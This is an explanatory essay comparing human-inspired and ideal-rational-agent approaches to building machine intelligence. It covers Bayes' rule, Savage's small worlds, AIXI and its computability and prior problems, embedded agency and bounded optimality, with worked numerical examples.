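# Building machine intelligence on the pattern of the human mind rather than on an ideal rational agent

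## What are the two ways to design a machine mind?

Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) have followed two broad strategies for building a machine that can handle as wide a range of problems as a person can. Some start from a mathematical definition of rational behaviour and look for programs that approximate it. The result is a de novo design, one that does not copy any existing mind. Others start from the human mind, the one general intelligence known to work, and try to reproduce its structure, its development or its way of being alive. Both strategies go back to the first decades of the field, and individual researchers have often mixed them.

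### The ideal rational agent

An agent is anything that perceives its surroundings and acts on them, regardless of what happens inside it. Russell and Norvig (1995) give people, robots and computer programs as examples in *Intelligent Agents*, the second chapter of their textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*. *What is Artificial Intelligence?*, the opening of another textbook, treats two agents that change the world in the same way as equally good, however differently they work.

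Judging behaviour requires a scale. Utility is a number that expresses how much an agent values an outcome. The expected utility of an action is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. Those probabilities should change as evidence comes in, and Bayes' rule gives the size of the change:

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

H is a hypothesis and E is a piece of evidence. P(H) is the prior, the probability of the hypothesis before seeing the evidence. P(E | H) is the probability of seeing the evidence if the hypothesis is true, and P(E) is the probability of seeing it whether or not the hypothesis is true. The result, P(H | E), is the probability of the hypothesis after seeing the evidence.

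Suppose a hospital delivery robot can take a long corridor, which is always open and has a utility of 6, or a short one, which has a utility of 10 if it is clear and 0 if a parked bed blocks it. The prior probability that the short corridor is blocked is 0.2, so its expected utility is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8, and the robot should take it. Then a ceiling camera signals that the short corridor is blocked. The camera gives this signal 90% of the time when the corridor is blocked and 10% of the time when it is clear, so the probability of a signal is 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.26. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the corridor is blocked rises to 0.18 / 0.26, or about 0.69. The expected utility of the short corridor falls to about 3.1, so the robot should take the long one.

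By the same figures, a robot that checks the camera before every trip averages 8.76 instead of 8, so checking is worthwhile whenever the check itself takes away less than 0.76. Russell and Norvig likewise argue that a rational agent looks before crossing a busy road because looking improves the result it can expect.

An ideal rational agent always takes the action with the highest expected utility, given beliefs updated by Bayes' rule. Russell and Norvig's definition is a little broader. For every possible sequence of perceptions, their agent does whatever it can expect to score best on a performance measure set by an outside observer, given those perceptions and any built-in knowledge. The agent does not need to know the future to be rational. In their example, a man crosses an empty street to greet a friend, and a cargo door from a passing airliner falls on him. He acted rationally because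 nothing he had perceived gave him reason to expect the accident.

*If We Succeed* (Russell, 2022) traces the case for putting preferences on a single numerical scale from Aristotle's remarks on means and ends to the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern. They proved that if an agent's preferences meet certain conditions, an observer can treat the agent as maximising the expectation of some utility function. One condition is transitivity, which requires an agent that prefers A to B and B to C to prefer A to C. The theorem concerns the pattern of the agent's choices and does not require the agent to calculate expected utility.

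That leaves the designer free to choose the mechanism. Another example from Russell and Norvig is a calculator's square-root function, which must take any positive number and return a number whose square equals it to about 15 decimal places. In this small case of de novo design, a programmer can meet the specification with a few lines of code that improve a first guess step by step, without studying how people calculate square roots. A complete table of right answers would also meet a specification, but for chess alone the table would need about 35^100 entries. De novo design therefore depends on finding compact programs for general intelligence, as programmers did for square roots.

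### Cognitive architectures and Turing's child machine

Researchers who model machines on the human mind usually begin with its cognitive architecture, meaning its fixed structures, such as memory, perception, action and control, and the way they work together. This architecture is separate from the knowledge it holds. *Towards a Category-theoretic Comparative Framework for Artificial General Intelligence* (de los Riscos, Corbacho and Arbib, 2026) illustrates the difference with a doctor who follows the same routine for every patient, from symptoms to diagnosis to treatment to a check on the outcome. A new disease may force the doctor to split one diagnosis into two, but the routine stays the same. Several research groups have turned theories of human cognitive architecture into working software, the best known being Soar and ACT-R.

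The British mathematician Alan Turing proposed copying a child's mind. In the imitation game, now better known as the Turing test, an interrogator tries to tell a machine from a person by their written answers. Turing (1950) guessed that a machine could play the game well with a store of no more than 10^9 binary digits. He wrote about a thousand digits of program a day, and at that rate sixty people would need fifty years to fill that store, even if they threw nothing away. He wanted a faster method. He reasoned that an adult mind is the product of its state at birth, its education and its other experience, so one could program a child's mind and then educate it.

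Starting with a child's mind would save work only if that mind was simple. Turing hoped that it resembled a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets". He did not expect the first child machine to be a good one, so the experimenter would build one, teach it, see how well it learned, and try another. Turing compared this to evolution, with the experimenter's judgement in place of natural selection. He expected it to go faster because an experimenter who finds the cause of a weakness can choose a change to fix it.

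Turing proposed to teach the machine partly through rewards and punishments. A punishment would make it less likely to repeat what it had just done, and a reward more likely. But he noted that a pupil taught only this way can receive no more information than the number of rewards and punishments, so the teacher would also need a language for giving instructions. He left open how much to build in at the start, and thought one might even include a complete system of logical inference. He had little evidence that the approach worked. He had taught one child machine "a few things", but by a method he considered too unorthodox to count as a real success.

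Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two American pioneers of AI, modeled adult reasoning instead. Their General Problem Solver (1961) compared the present situation with the goal and chose a step that would reduce the difference. *Introduction*, the first chapter of a later edition of Russell and Norvig's textbook, says that they wanted more than correct solutions. They compared the program's reasoning steps with those of people solving the same problems. A close match suggests that the program and the people share some mechanisms, but it does not show that those mechanisms are good. The textbook adds that early authors often confused the two claims.

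### How rationality became the standard

Russell writes that some early work aimed to emulate human cognition, but "the notion that won out was rationality". He calls the result the standard model, in which people specify an objective and the machine works out how to achieve it. A route planner that minimises travel time fits this model, as does much of control theory, statistics and economics. *Rationality and its Roles in Reasoning* surveys the roles that the economists' idea of rationality plays in AI, and treats both choice and inference as central to thinking.

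Russell and Norvig's textbook gives two reasons for preferring the rational agent. Rational action covers more than correct reasoning, since pulling a hand off a hot stove is rational but involves no inference. A mathematical standard also suits scientific work better than human behaviour does, because human behaviour is adapted to one environment. The textbook compares this with flight, which people achieved after the Wright brothers and others stopped imitating birds and turned to wind tunnels and aerodynamics.

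The analogy with flight is weaker than it looks, because everyone agreed on what counted as flying. De los Riscos and colleagues observe that general machine intelligence still has no single formal definition, and that no formal framework exists for comparing the rival architectures. A supporter of the standard model can answer that expected utility provides the definition. Much of the dispute between the two camps is about whether it can do so in a world that nobody fully understands.

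No one expects to build a perfectly rational machine. *Introduction* concedes that the computations are too heavy and keeps perfect rationality only as a starting point for analysis. An essay on the website Edge points out that a decision to pull a pedestrian out of the path of a car is of little use if it takes more than a few seconds. *(Ir)rationality in AI* (2023), a survey of the field, reports that practitioners seldom aim at perfect rationality. The disagreement is over which starting point to approximate or adapt.

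### Yudkowsky's use of human cognition as evidence

Eliezer Yudkowsky, then a research fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, took a position between the two strategies in *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (2002). He used the human mind as evidence about what a working design must contain, without making human likeness the goal. He blamed much of AI's disappointing record on "physics envy", the hope that one simple principle would explain intelligence. In his view the human mind is a system of interdependent parts, each with a job inside the system. He pointed out that without a heart, a person's whole system stops rather than becoming less efficient.

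He described five levels of organisation. The lowest is code, which corresponds to neurons in the brain. The next is the sensory modalities, such as vision, which also supply mental imagery. Concepts draw on sensory experience, thoughts combine concepts, and deliberation strings thoughts together to answer questions and reach goals. To illustrate the levels, he asked readers to picture a triangular light bulb. He saw a glass pyramid with smoothed edges. In under a second, his mind had picked out shape as the relevant feature of "triangular", turned a flat figure into a solid one, and rounded off glass edges that would otherwise cut the hand. A program that stores "light bulb" only as a label linked to other labels lacks the information needed for any of these steps.

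Yudkowsky thought the field's most damaging mistake was leaving out the lower levels. He imagined researchers who do not know how addition works and so store the answer to every sum of two 32-bit numbers. They would need eighteen billion billion entries, while an ordinary processor adds the numbers bit by bit. He admitted that the comparison was partly unfair and did not prove that real AI projects had failed because they left out the lower levels. He also conceded that the failure of past AI without senses did not show that AI needs them, since AI without two legs had failed too. He based his case on a theory of what the senses do for thinking, and he had no working system to support it.

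On other points he departed from the human pattern. He wrote that evolution is "a useful inspiration but a dangerous template" because it cannot plan ahead, while a designer can change several parts at once for a later purpose. He thought a machine might reason without language and learn human speech much later. He also replaced human motives, which he regarded as a tangle of separately evolved drives, with the classical rule that an event's value is its own utility plus the probability-weighted utilities of its likely consequences. The design thus combines an account of thinking drawn from humans with the goals of an ideal rational agent.

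### Why current systems fit neither strategy

Reinforcement learning, a descendant of Turing's rewards and punishments, is learning by trial and error from a reward signal. At each step the learner observes its situation, acts, and receives a number as its reward. It looks for a policy, a rule that assigns an action to each situation, with the highest expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where r₀, r₁ and r₂ are successive rewards and γ is a factor below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Some programs estimate how much reward each situation is likely to lead to, and others adjust the policy directly. Russell cites backgammon and Go, which has about 10^170 positions, as problems that researchers have tackled this way.

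A language model is a very large neural network that developers train to predict the next word of a text. The network is made of simple units joined by adjustable numbers called weights. At each point in the training text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next word (strictly, to fragments of words), and an algorithm shifts the weights slightly to make the actual next word more probable. Russell noted that such systems process thousands of times more text in a few days than any person has ever read. Developers usually then train the model on examples of good answers, and after that by reinforcement learning, with rewards based on human ratings or automatic checks.

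Both methods resemble the standard model, since people choose a quantity and an algorithm improves it. But the quantity guides the training, and the resulting network need not calculate expected utilities or revise its beliefs by Bayes' rule. Language models also owe a great deal to people, who wrote the text and supplied the ratings, but they don't copy the human mind's architecture or its development in childhood. Early large language models also reversed the order of development that Yudkowsky expected, acquiring fluent language from text alone, without any senses.

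Turing's notebook comparison also doesn't settle whether neural networks follow the pattern of the human mind or that of an ideal rational agent. Buckner's *From Deep Learning to Rational Machines* (2023) places deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks, with the philosophers who derive knowledge from experience. A team at the AI company DeepMind described its Go program as starting from a blank slate. Buckner replies to critics of such claims that almost no serious thinker has believed in a mind with no structure at all, which would learn nothing from any amount of experience. Every learner starts with some built-in structure, and the designers of neural networks chose theirs mostly because it trained well, without deriving it from a theory of rationality or checking it against human psychology.

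### Convenient, best or only

People who favour the human pattern may be making any of three claims. The most modest, which Turing argued, is that human structure saves labour by giving the builder a starting point. This claim requires only that copying gets a project to something useful sooner, and the builder can discard the copied parts later.

A stronger claim is that human structure is the best starting point. Testing it requires building machines both ways, with similar resources, and comparing them on the same tasks. For a related dispute, Buckner proposes a contest of this kind between machines programmed with abstract knowledge and machines that must learn it from experience. The result may depend on what the judges measure, since the most capable design need not be the safest or the cheapest.

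The strongest claim is that a machine mind can only be built by starting from human structure or some feature of human life. One generally intelligent machine built another way would refute this claim, but failed attempts could not prove it, because untried designs would remain. Its defenders therefore need an argument from principle, and some base one on autopoiesis, a living thing's continuous production of its own parts. Humans are the only known example of general intelligence, which gives a builder good reason to look at them first but does not show that other kinds of mind are impossible. Yudkowsky, who learned much of his design from people, thought human general intelligence was only one particular kind.

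## What does the ideal rational agent take for granted about its world?

The hospital delivery robot in the previous section had an easy problem because its designers had listed the possible routes, obstacles and outcomes in advance. The robot only had to apply Bayes' rule and expected utility to that list. But the designers assumed the long corridor would always be open, so the calculation leaves out the possibility that a burst pipe floods the corridor. The case against the ideal rational agent begins with such omissions.

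### Savage's small worlds

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem applies to gambles with known probabilities, such as casino games. In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), the American statistician Leonard Savage extended it to gambles whose probabilities nobody knows, such as bets on horse races. He proved that a person whose choices meet certain consistency conditions behaves as though she had assigned a probability to every state of the world and a utility to every outcome, and then maximised expected utility. These probabilities are subjective. They describe how she bets, and another person with the same information may bet differently.

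Savage meant the theory for what he called a small world, a decision problem whose possible states and consequences a person can examine in advance. In a large world, some possibilities can't be examined until they arise. In *Rational Decisions in Large Worlds* (2007), the economist Ken Binmore recalls that Savage used the proverb "look before you leap" for small worlds and "cross that bridge when you come to it" for large ones. Binmore's *On the Foundations of Decision Theory* (2017) reports that Savage thought it "preposterous" and "utterly ridiculous" to apply his theory outside a small world. *Making decisions in large worlds* says that Savage spent the second half of his book on different ideas for large worlds, and that those who know of this attempt usually call it a failure.

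The restriction follows from Savage's view of where a prior comes from. In Binmore's reconstruction, a person first imagines each course that events might take and asks what probabilities her gut feelings would suggest after it. Her answers will probably conflict, so she adjusts them, trusting some snap judgements more than others, until they are consistent. She can derive them all from a single prior by Bayes' rule only after this, which saves her from having to remember each one. Savage likewise revised his own answers to a set of choice problems until they were consistent, after the French economist Maurice Allais showed him that they were not.

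Nobody can complete this procedure in a large world, because it requires considering everything one might ever learn. Binmore remarks that no one would blame Isaac Newton for failing to consider that a photon might be in two places at once. Robot designers face a smaller version of this difficulty in the frame problem, which is how to work out what an action leaves unchanged without checking every fact.

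### Consistent beliefs can be wrong

A Dutch book is a set of bets that guarantees a loss. Savage's conditions protect a person from Dutch books, assuming she must always take one side of any bet, but they do not make her probabilities accurate. In Binmore's example, a roulette player who feels lucky and bets accordingly can satisfy all of Savage's conditions even though her probabilities differ from the wheel's frequencies. He also points out that physicists keep using quantum theory and relativity, which contradict each other where they overlap, because each predicts accurately in its own domain. Physicists evidently weigh accuracy against consistency, while Savage's formal theory covers only consistency.

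An ideal rational agent can become almost certain of a false hypothesis if its designer left out the true one. Suppose an agent has to predict the tosses of a fair coin, but its designer has allowed only two hypotheses, that the coin lands heads 70% of the time or that it lands heads 30% of the time. Each has a prior of 0.5. Every head multiplies the odds in favour of the 70% hypothesis by 0.7/0.3, or 7/3, and every tail divides them by the same amount. After 55 heads and 45 tails, the odds are (7/3)^10, or about 4,800 to 1, so the agent is 99.98% certain that the coin favours heads.

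This can happen in an ordinary run of tosses. With a fair coin, heads and tails differ by ten or more in about 37% of runs of 100 tosses. The typical gap grows as the run gets longer, so more evidence tends to make the agent more certain. When the lead switches between heads and tails, as it will from time to time, the agent becomes nearly certain of the other false hypothesis.

Suppose that after the 55 heads someone offers the agent tickets that cost 60 cents and pay a dollar if the next toss is heads. The agent expects to gain about 10 cents on each ticket, but on average it loses 10 cents. It has applied Bayes' rule correctly, and nobody could make a Dutch book against it.

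A statistician would soon suspect that something was wrong, because a coin that lands heads 70% of the time gives 55 or fewer heads in only about one in a thousand runs of 100 tosses. But Bayes' rule only compares the hypotheses on the list with one another, so a hypothesis can end up with a high probability just by fitting the data less badly than its rival. Adding the fair coin to the list solves the problem. Even if the designer gives it a prior of only 1% and splits the rest equally between the other two, its probability after the same 100 tosses is about 64%. The designer has to think of the fair coin first, though. Adding a hypothesis called "something else" doesn't help much, because Bayes' rule requires the probability of 55 heads under that hypothesis, and "something else" doesn't specify one.

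Bayesians often answer worries about the prior with convergence theorems, which show that an agent's probabilities approach the true ones as evidence accumulates. According to Binmore, the standard case requires a finite set of possible states, each with a prior above zero. The fair coin fails this second condition because its prior was zero. Similarly, Leike and Hutter (2015) note in *On the Computability of AIXI* that agents that learn by Bayes' rule typically work well only if the true environment is among their hypotheses.

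An agent could extend its list of possibilities when something unforeseen happens, but Bayes' rule has no step for doing so. Binmore argues that the surprise may also give a person good reason to rethink her old beliefs. She might have thought one event more likely than another, and reverse that judgement once she examines a possibility she had neglected. In a large world she would be foolish not to think again, but in Savage's small world the reversal would be irrational, because she would already have taken the possibility into account.

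Binmore's own proposal gives new events a range of probabilities instead of a single one. If an urn holds 10 red balls and 20 others that are black or white in unknown proportions, a person who knows only this can say that the probability of drawing a white ball lies between 0 and 2/3. Binmore would value a bet on white using an average of these two limits, which departs from expected utility theory.

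He denies only that Bayesian decision theory is the one rational way to decide in every situation. He has no objection to a statistician who uses a prior because similar ones have worked well in similar problems. He also accepts Bayesian decision theory in the study of games, because a game is a small world almost by definition. For the same reason, the success of AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned Go without studying human games, does not refute his view. He does not propose people as a better model either, since he thinks most of them behave irrationally much of the time.

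### AIXI puts every computable world on the list

If the trouble is that the list of hypotheses is too short, a natural fix is to make it as long as possible. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter did this in 2000 with AIXI, a mathematical definition of an agent whose hypotheses cover every environment that a computer program could produce. They include a fair coin, as well as Newton's physics and its successors if a computer can simulate them. AIXI is thus an attempt to turn the large world into a small one by examining everything in advance.

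Hutter (2009), in *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence*, writes the definition in one line. In the version below, the brackets after each "max" and each Σ, the sign for a sum, show what it ranges over:

aₖ := arg max(aₖ) Σ(oₖrₖ) … max(aₘ) Σ(oₘrₘ) [rₖ + … + rₘ] × Σ(q : U(q, a₁…aₘ) = o₁r₁…oₘrₘ) 2^(−ℓ(q))

The agent and its environment interact in cycles. In cycle k, the agent takes an action aₖ and then receives an observation oₖ, such as a camera image, and a reward rₖ. The agent's life ends with cycle m.

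The formula is easiest to read from the right. U is a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. Each program q is a hypothesis about the environment that turns the agent's actions into observations and rewards. ℓ(q) is q's length in bits, so its prior, 2^(−ℓ(q)), halves with every extra bit. The last sum adds the priors of all the programs that would produce a given sequence of observations and rewards in response to a given sequence of actions.

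The bracket [rₖ + … + rₘ] is the total reward from the current cycle to the last. Each Σ to its left averages over what the environment might do in one cycle, and each "max" picks the best action for that cycle. The two alternate because the agent will see the result of one action before it chooses the next, much as a chess player plans a response to each move the opponent might make. The "arg max" at the start selects the first action of the best plan.

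Suppose only two programs are still consistent with what the agent has seen, one 3 digits long and the other 5. Their weights are 1/8 and 1/32, so the agent gives the shorter program a probability of 80% and the longer one 20%. If pulling a lever brings a reward of 1 under the shorter program and 0 under the longer one, the expected reward is 0.8. If the agent pulls the lever and receives nothing, it discards the shorter program. AIXI always has infinitely many programs left, but *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012) describes its learning in the same way, as the elimination of programs that the history has contradicted.

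The preference for short programs is a version of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Ray Solomonoff introduced this preference in the 1960s in a theory that covered prediction but not action. The theory guarantees that if a program generates a sequence of digits, Solomonoff's method will make only a limited number of wrong predictions, with a limit proportional to the length of the shortest program that generates it. An agent of this kind would quickly learn that the coin was fair.

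AIXI assumes that its world is computable, which *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) calls widely accepted but not entirely undisputed. It also assumes that a reward arrives in every cycle and that someone has decided how much later rewards should count. Under these assumptions, AIXI is optimal in the sense that no other agent has a higher expected reward averaged over all computable environments, weighted by the prior. Other agents may still do better in some environments.

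### No computer can run it

The first problem with such a long list is that no computer can work through it. To evaluate the formula, a computer would have to know which programs eventually produce the required output and which run forever without doing so. *A Gentle Introduction to Quantum Computing Algorithms with Applications to Universal Prediction* (2020) explains that no general method can determine this for every program. It also describes AIXItl, a version of AIXI that limits the length and running time of the programs it considers. But even a limit of 100 binary digits, which is too short for much of a program, allows about 2.5 × 10^30 strings.

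A weaker requirement, called limit computability, is that a computer should be able to produce a series of answers that approach the correct one, even if nobody can tell how close the latest answer is. Leike and Hutter think that any definition of a perfect agent must meet this requirement if it is to guide practical research. Hutter had written in 2009 that AIXI did, but he and Leike prove that, as usually defined, it does not. One reason is that two actions may have exactly the same value, and a computer that keeps refining its estimates may never determine that they are tied. Another is that the usual definition for an agent with an unlimited life counts only futures in which the agent survives forever. Leike and Hutter fix both problems by changing the definition of value and by accepting an action whose value is within a small margin of the best. This modified AIXI is limit computable,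 though still far beyond practical use.

Smaller problems are hard too. To apply Bayes' rule, a program has to calculate the probability of the evidence, P(E), by summing over all the hypotheses. A robot that is uncertain about 50 yes-or-no facts has 2^50 combinations to consider, or about 10^15. Programmers can often avoid most of this work when the facts are largely independent, but not always. Exact Bayesian inference in networks of linked variables is NP-hard, which means it is at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. Nobody has found a fast method that works for all such networks.

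Planning becomes harder when the agent can't see everything that matters. If the agent always knows the full state of its surroundings, a computer can find the best plan in a time that grows only moderately with the size of the problem. If the agent sees only part of the state and has a fixed number of steps, even deciding whether some plan will reach a given expected reward is PSPACE-complete, which means it is at least as hard as any NP problem and, most computer scientists believe, harder. Without a limit on the number of steps, planning is undecidable, meaning no algorithm can solve every case. Leike and Hutter, who cite these results, add that the fixed-length problem is just as hard when the agent's actions only gather information, as when a doctor orders tests for a patient whose disease does not change.

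These results concern the worst case. Genewein and colleagues note that approximate methods often do well in practice with far less computation than the worst case requires. The results also apply to people, who must be using approximations too. The theorems show that some shortcut is necessary but give no reason to prefer the human ones, so a builder who copies those is assuming that they suit the problems the machine will face.

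### The prior can keep the agent from learning

Even with unlimited computing power, the agent's prior would depend on the choice of U, because the length of a program depends on the machine that runs it, just as the length of a sentence depends on the language. The choice matters little for Solomonoff's predictions, because any universal machine can simulate any other using a translation program of fixed length. Changing the machine therefore adds at most a constant to the limit on wrong predictions. Hutter at first expected something similar for AIXI, and *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* describes the dependence as slight.

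Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, prove that the choice of universal machine can have an enormous effect on the agent's behavior. In one example, the agent earns a reward of 1 for each binary digit it predicts correctly. A poor policy that gets only every third digit right earns an average of 1/3, while guessing at random would earn 1/2. Leike and Hutter construct an environment that behaves normally as long as the agent follows this policy, but gives no further reward once the agent departs from it. They then choose a machine on which this environment has a very short program.

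If the agent gives the punishing environment a weight of about 91% and all the others the remaining 9%, it expects a reward of at most 0.09 from departing from the policy. It will follow the policy as long as it expects more than 0.1 from doing so, and it expects about 0.33. Experience can't correct the agent's belief, because the punishing environment and the normal ones produce exactly the same observations until the agent departs from the policy. This is called a dogmatic prior, and one can be built for any policy that a computer can carry out.

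The agent in the coin example failed because its list of hypotheses did not include the true one. AIXI with a dogmatic prior has the true hypothesis on its list but never takes the action that would reveal that it is true. It learns to predict the results of the actions it takes, but not necessarily what would have happened if it had acted differently. Adding hypotheses is therefore a good repair for an agent that only predicts, but a much less reliable one for an agent whose actions determine what it sees.

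Another bad prior makes every policy equally good if the agent has a limited life. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) also describes one that prevents AIXItl from acting at all.

These results also weaken the claim that AIXI is optimal. Shane Legg and Hutter proposed measuring an agent's intelligence by its expected reward across all computable environments, with more weight on the simpler ones. AIXI gets the highest possible score if the measure and the agent use the same machine. If they use different machines, AIXI's score can be close to the lowest possible, and on some machines an agent that does nothing scores almost as high as any agent can. AIXI is also Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. But Leike and Hutter prove that every policy is Pareto optimal among all computable environments,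 because for any policy there is an environment that rewards it and penalizes other policies. They conclude that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence that depends on the choice of machine.

A defender can fairly object that nobody would choose such a machine. Leike and Hutter agree that the machines in their proofs are unnatural, but they know of no satisfactory definition of a natural one. One could require that the chosen machine and some reference machine can imitate each other with short translation programs, but that leaves the same problem of choosing the reference machine.

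Another remedy is to make the agent explore more than its own calculations recommend. One such agent, BayesExp, comes to perform as well as possible on average over time, whatever machine defines its prior. To do this, it has to try actions it has good reason to think very damaging or dangerous. It may also end up in a trap, a part of the environment with low rewards and no way out, and still count as successful because it does as well as any agent could from there. The difficulty mostly disappears in environments where the agent can recover from any mistake, but some robots could make mistakes they can't recover from, such as falling down a lift shaft.

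Genewein and colleagues, who include Hutter and Legg, accept that the choice of machine may matter in practice. They suggest that the answer may be to collect as much data as possible from interesting sources and train a general predictor on it. This is sensible, but it changes the character of the design, because much of the available data is text that people wrote. The bias that the definition leaves unspecified would then come largely from human minds.

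### The agent is missing from its own world

AIXI also treats itself as separate from the world it acts on. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) compares it to a person playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses the buttons but does not think the game is simulating him. AIXI assumes that nothing in the environment can change how it chooses its actions. But a real machine runs on hardware that can overheat or lose power, and someone can rewrite its program.

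The assumption is built into AIXI's list of hypotheses. The list contains only computable environments, and AIXI is not computable, so no environment on the list contains AIXI or a second AIXI that it might have to deal with. If AIXI existed, the true world would be missing from its list, just as the fair coin was missing from the other agent's. Computable approximations have a related problem. A program that exactly simulates a world with the agent in it must do at least as much computing as the agent, so an agent with a strict time limit will usually have to leave such programs out.

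Wyeth and Hutter tried a direct repair, which they call joint AIXI. It applies Solomonoff's prior to the whole history of actions and observations, so the agent must predict its own actions too. Joint AIXI can fail to learn even a trivial environment in which each signal it receives is a copy of the action it has just taken. The proof, however, relies on an adversary who picks the worst possible sequence of actions. An agent that chose its own actions might never produce such a sequence, and Wyeth and Hutter do not know how joint AIXI would behave in ordinary use. They also show that if the probabilities are rescaled to add up to one, it can learn any deterministic environment, even when an adversary picks the actions.

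An older repair gives both the agent and the programs on its list access to a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers certain questions about programs, including programs that use the device. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California used it to define a version of AIXI that is on its own list. Wyeth and Hutter think highly of this approach, partly because a computer could in principle approximate the result. They think its main weakness is that the agent still has unlimited computing power.

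*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) offers the fullest reply so far. Its agents' hypotheses are whole universes that include the agent, and the agents predict their own actions together with everything else. This requires a set of hypotheses that already contains the agents who reason with it, which is hard to construct. Suppose that two agents each keep a list of policies the other might follow. The best policy that each works out from its own list may not be on the other's list. Adding it there changes the other agent's beliefs and so its best policy, which may now be missing from the first agent's list. The paper proves that a suitable predictor exists and that its set of hypotheses includes every computable universe. Agents that use this predictor come to predict each other correctly.

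The proof removes a serious objection in principle, but it doesn't provide a program that anyone could run. It also reopens the question of what a rational agent should do. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Classical game theory recommends defection even when the players are identical copies of one program. The agents in this new theory treat their own choice as evidence of what the copy will choose, so they cooperate. Philosophers have long disagreed about which choice is rational, so a designer who wants to derive a machine from the definition of rationality has to take a side first.

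### An ideal as a standard

Defenders of AIXI present it as an ideal rather than a design to build. Hutter calls it a gold standard for practical programs and compares it with the definition of perfect play in chess, which chess programs approximate but no computer can carry out in full. *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* describes it as closer to a theory or formal definition than to an algorithm. Genewein and colleagues regard it as an upper limit on machine intelligence and compare it with thermodynamics, which does not specify how to build a modern engine.

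AIXI can be a useful standard even though it is impossible to compute, and the version that allows a small margin of error can at least be approached. The theory also brings prediction, planning and exploration into one definition. AIXI needs no separate rule for exploration, because the agent explores when it expects the information to lead to more reward. It is hard to see how anyone could have stated the problems of the prior and of embeddedness so exactly without such a definition.

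The answer is less convincing on the problem of the prior. The thermodynamic limit on an engine's efficiency depends only on the temperatures between which it works, so two engineers who measure the same engine will agree on how far it falls short, but two theorists who choose different universal machines may rank the same two agents in opposite orders. The ideal holds up well as a standard for prediction, where the choice of machine adds only a constant, but it is much weaker as a standard for action.

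The ideal has also had little influence on how people build AI systems. Genewein and colleagues admit that the theory has not been the main driver of modern AI. But they argue that training a large network to predict text can be viewed as a limited form of Solomonoff's method, and that adding planning to such a predictor resembles the step from Solomonoff's method to AIXI. They consider these arguments neither complete nor conclusive.

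A designer with limited computing resources needs to know which of two imperfect programs uses them better. AIXI's definition ignores time and memory, so a slightly better decision ranks higher even if it takes a million times longer to reach. The definition of bounded optimality accounts for both, since a program is boundedly optimal if it is the best one that a given machine can run in a given environment.

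## Can rationality be redefined for agents with limited knowledge and time?

Bounded optimality is one of several theories that set a standard for rational behaviour without assuming that an agent has unlimited time or a complete list of possibilities. If one of them works, a designer could start from a definition of rationality that suits real machines and would have less reason to copy the human mind.

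### Simon's satisficing

Herbert Simon, who created the General Problem Solver with Newell, called his approach bounded rationality. He objected that the people and firms economists try to model have limited time and powers of deliberation. His best-known alternative to maximising is satisficing, in which an agent sets an aspiration level and accepts the first option that reaches it.

Suppose a woman selling a house gets one offer a week, equally likely to be anywhere between £200,000 and £300,000, and each week of waiting costs her £2,000. If she holds out for at least £280,000, one offer in five will be high enough. On average she will wait five weeks and sell for £290,000, which leaves £280,000 after the cost of waiting. Holding out for £260,000 or £290,000 would leave her with an average of £275,000. No other aspiration level would leave her with more than £280,000 on average, so in this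 case a satisficer with the right aspiration level is also a maximiser.

The calculation works only because she knows the range of offers, and it assumes that she should be satisficing at all. Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, make a similar complaint about Simon's work in general. Researchers could calculate the best aspiration level for certain problems, but they had no general way to compare a satisficer with an agent of another design.

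### Choosing the best program

Russell and Subramanian ask what a designer should try to optimise. Since perfect rationality is out of reach, an easier target is a program that eventually finds the action that was best when it started thinking. Such a chess program will choose the right move, but it may take 10^50 times too long. The statistician I. J. Good proposed taking into account the time deliberation takes, so that an agent would find the best combination of thinking and acting for each decision. But finding that combination is often harder than making the original decision.

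Russell and Subramanian's solution is to optimise the whole program instead of each decision:

l_opt = arg max(l ∈ L_M) Σ(E) p(E) × V(l, M, E)

M is the machine, with its particular speed and memory, and L_M is the set of all programs it can run. E is an environment in which the agent might have to work, and p(E) is the probability of that environment. V(l, M, E) is the utility of everything that happens when machine M runs program l in environment E, including the effects of any delay. The sum is the program's average utility, and "arg max" selects the program with the highest average. A computer with 8 megabytes of memory can hold about 2^67,000,000 different programs. Because that number is finite, at least one program must satisfy the definition.

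An automatic mail sorter must send each letter to a bin before the next one arrives. Suppose it has three procedures for reading an address, with speeds and qualities taken from a worked example by Russell and Subramanian. The first takes 2 seconds and earns an average reward of 0.2, the second takes 5 seconds and earns 0.5, and the third takes 7 seconds and earns 0.7. The next letter is equally likely to arrive at any moment in the next 10 seconds, and when it does, the sorter must use the best answer it has.

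If the sorter runs the three procedures in that order, the first finishes after 2 seconds and the second after 7. The third would finish after 14, which is always too late. There is a 50% chance that the next letter arrives when only the first answer is ready and a 30% chance that it arrives after the second is ready. The program is therefore worth 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.25, and no other order or selection does better. The most accurate procedure by itself is worth only 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. But on a machine twice as fast, it would be worth 0.65 × 0.7 = 0.455, and no other program would beat it.

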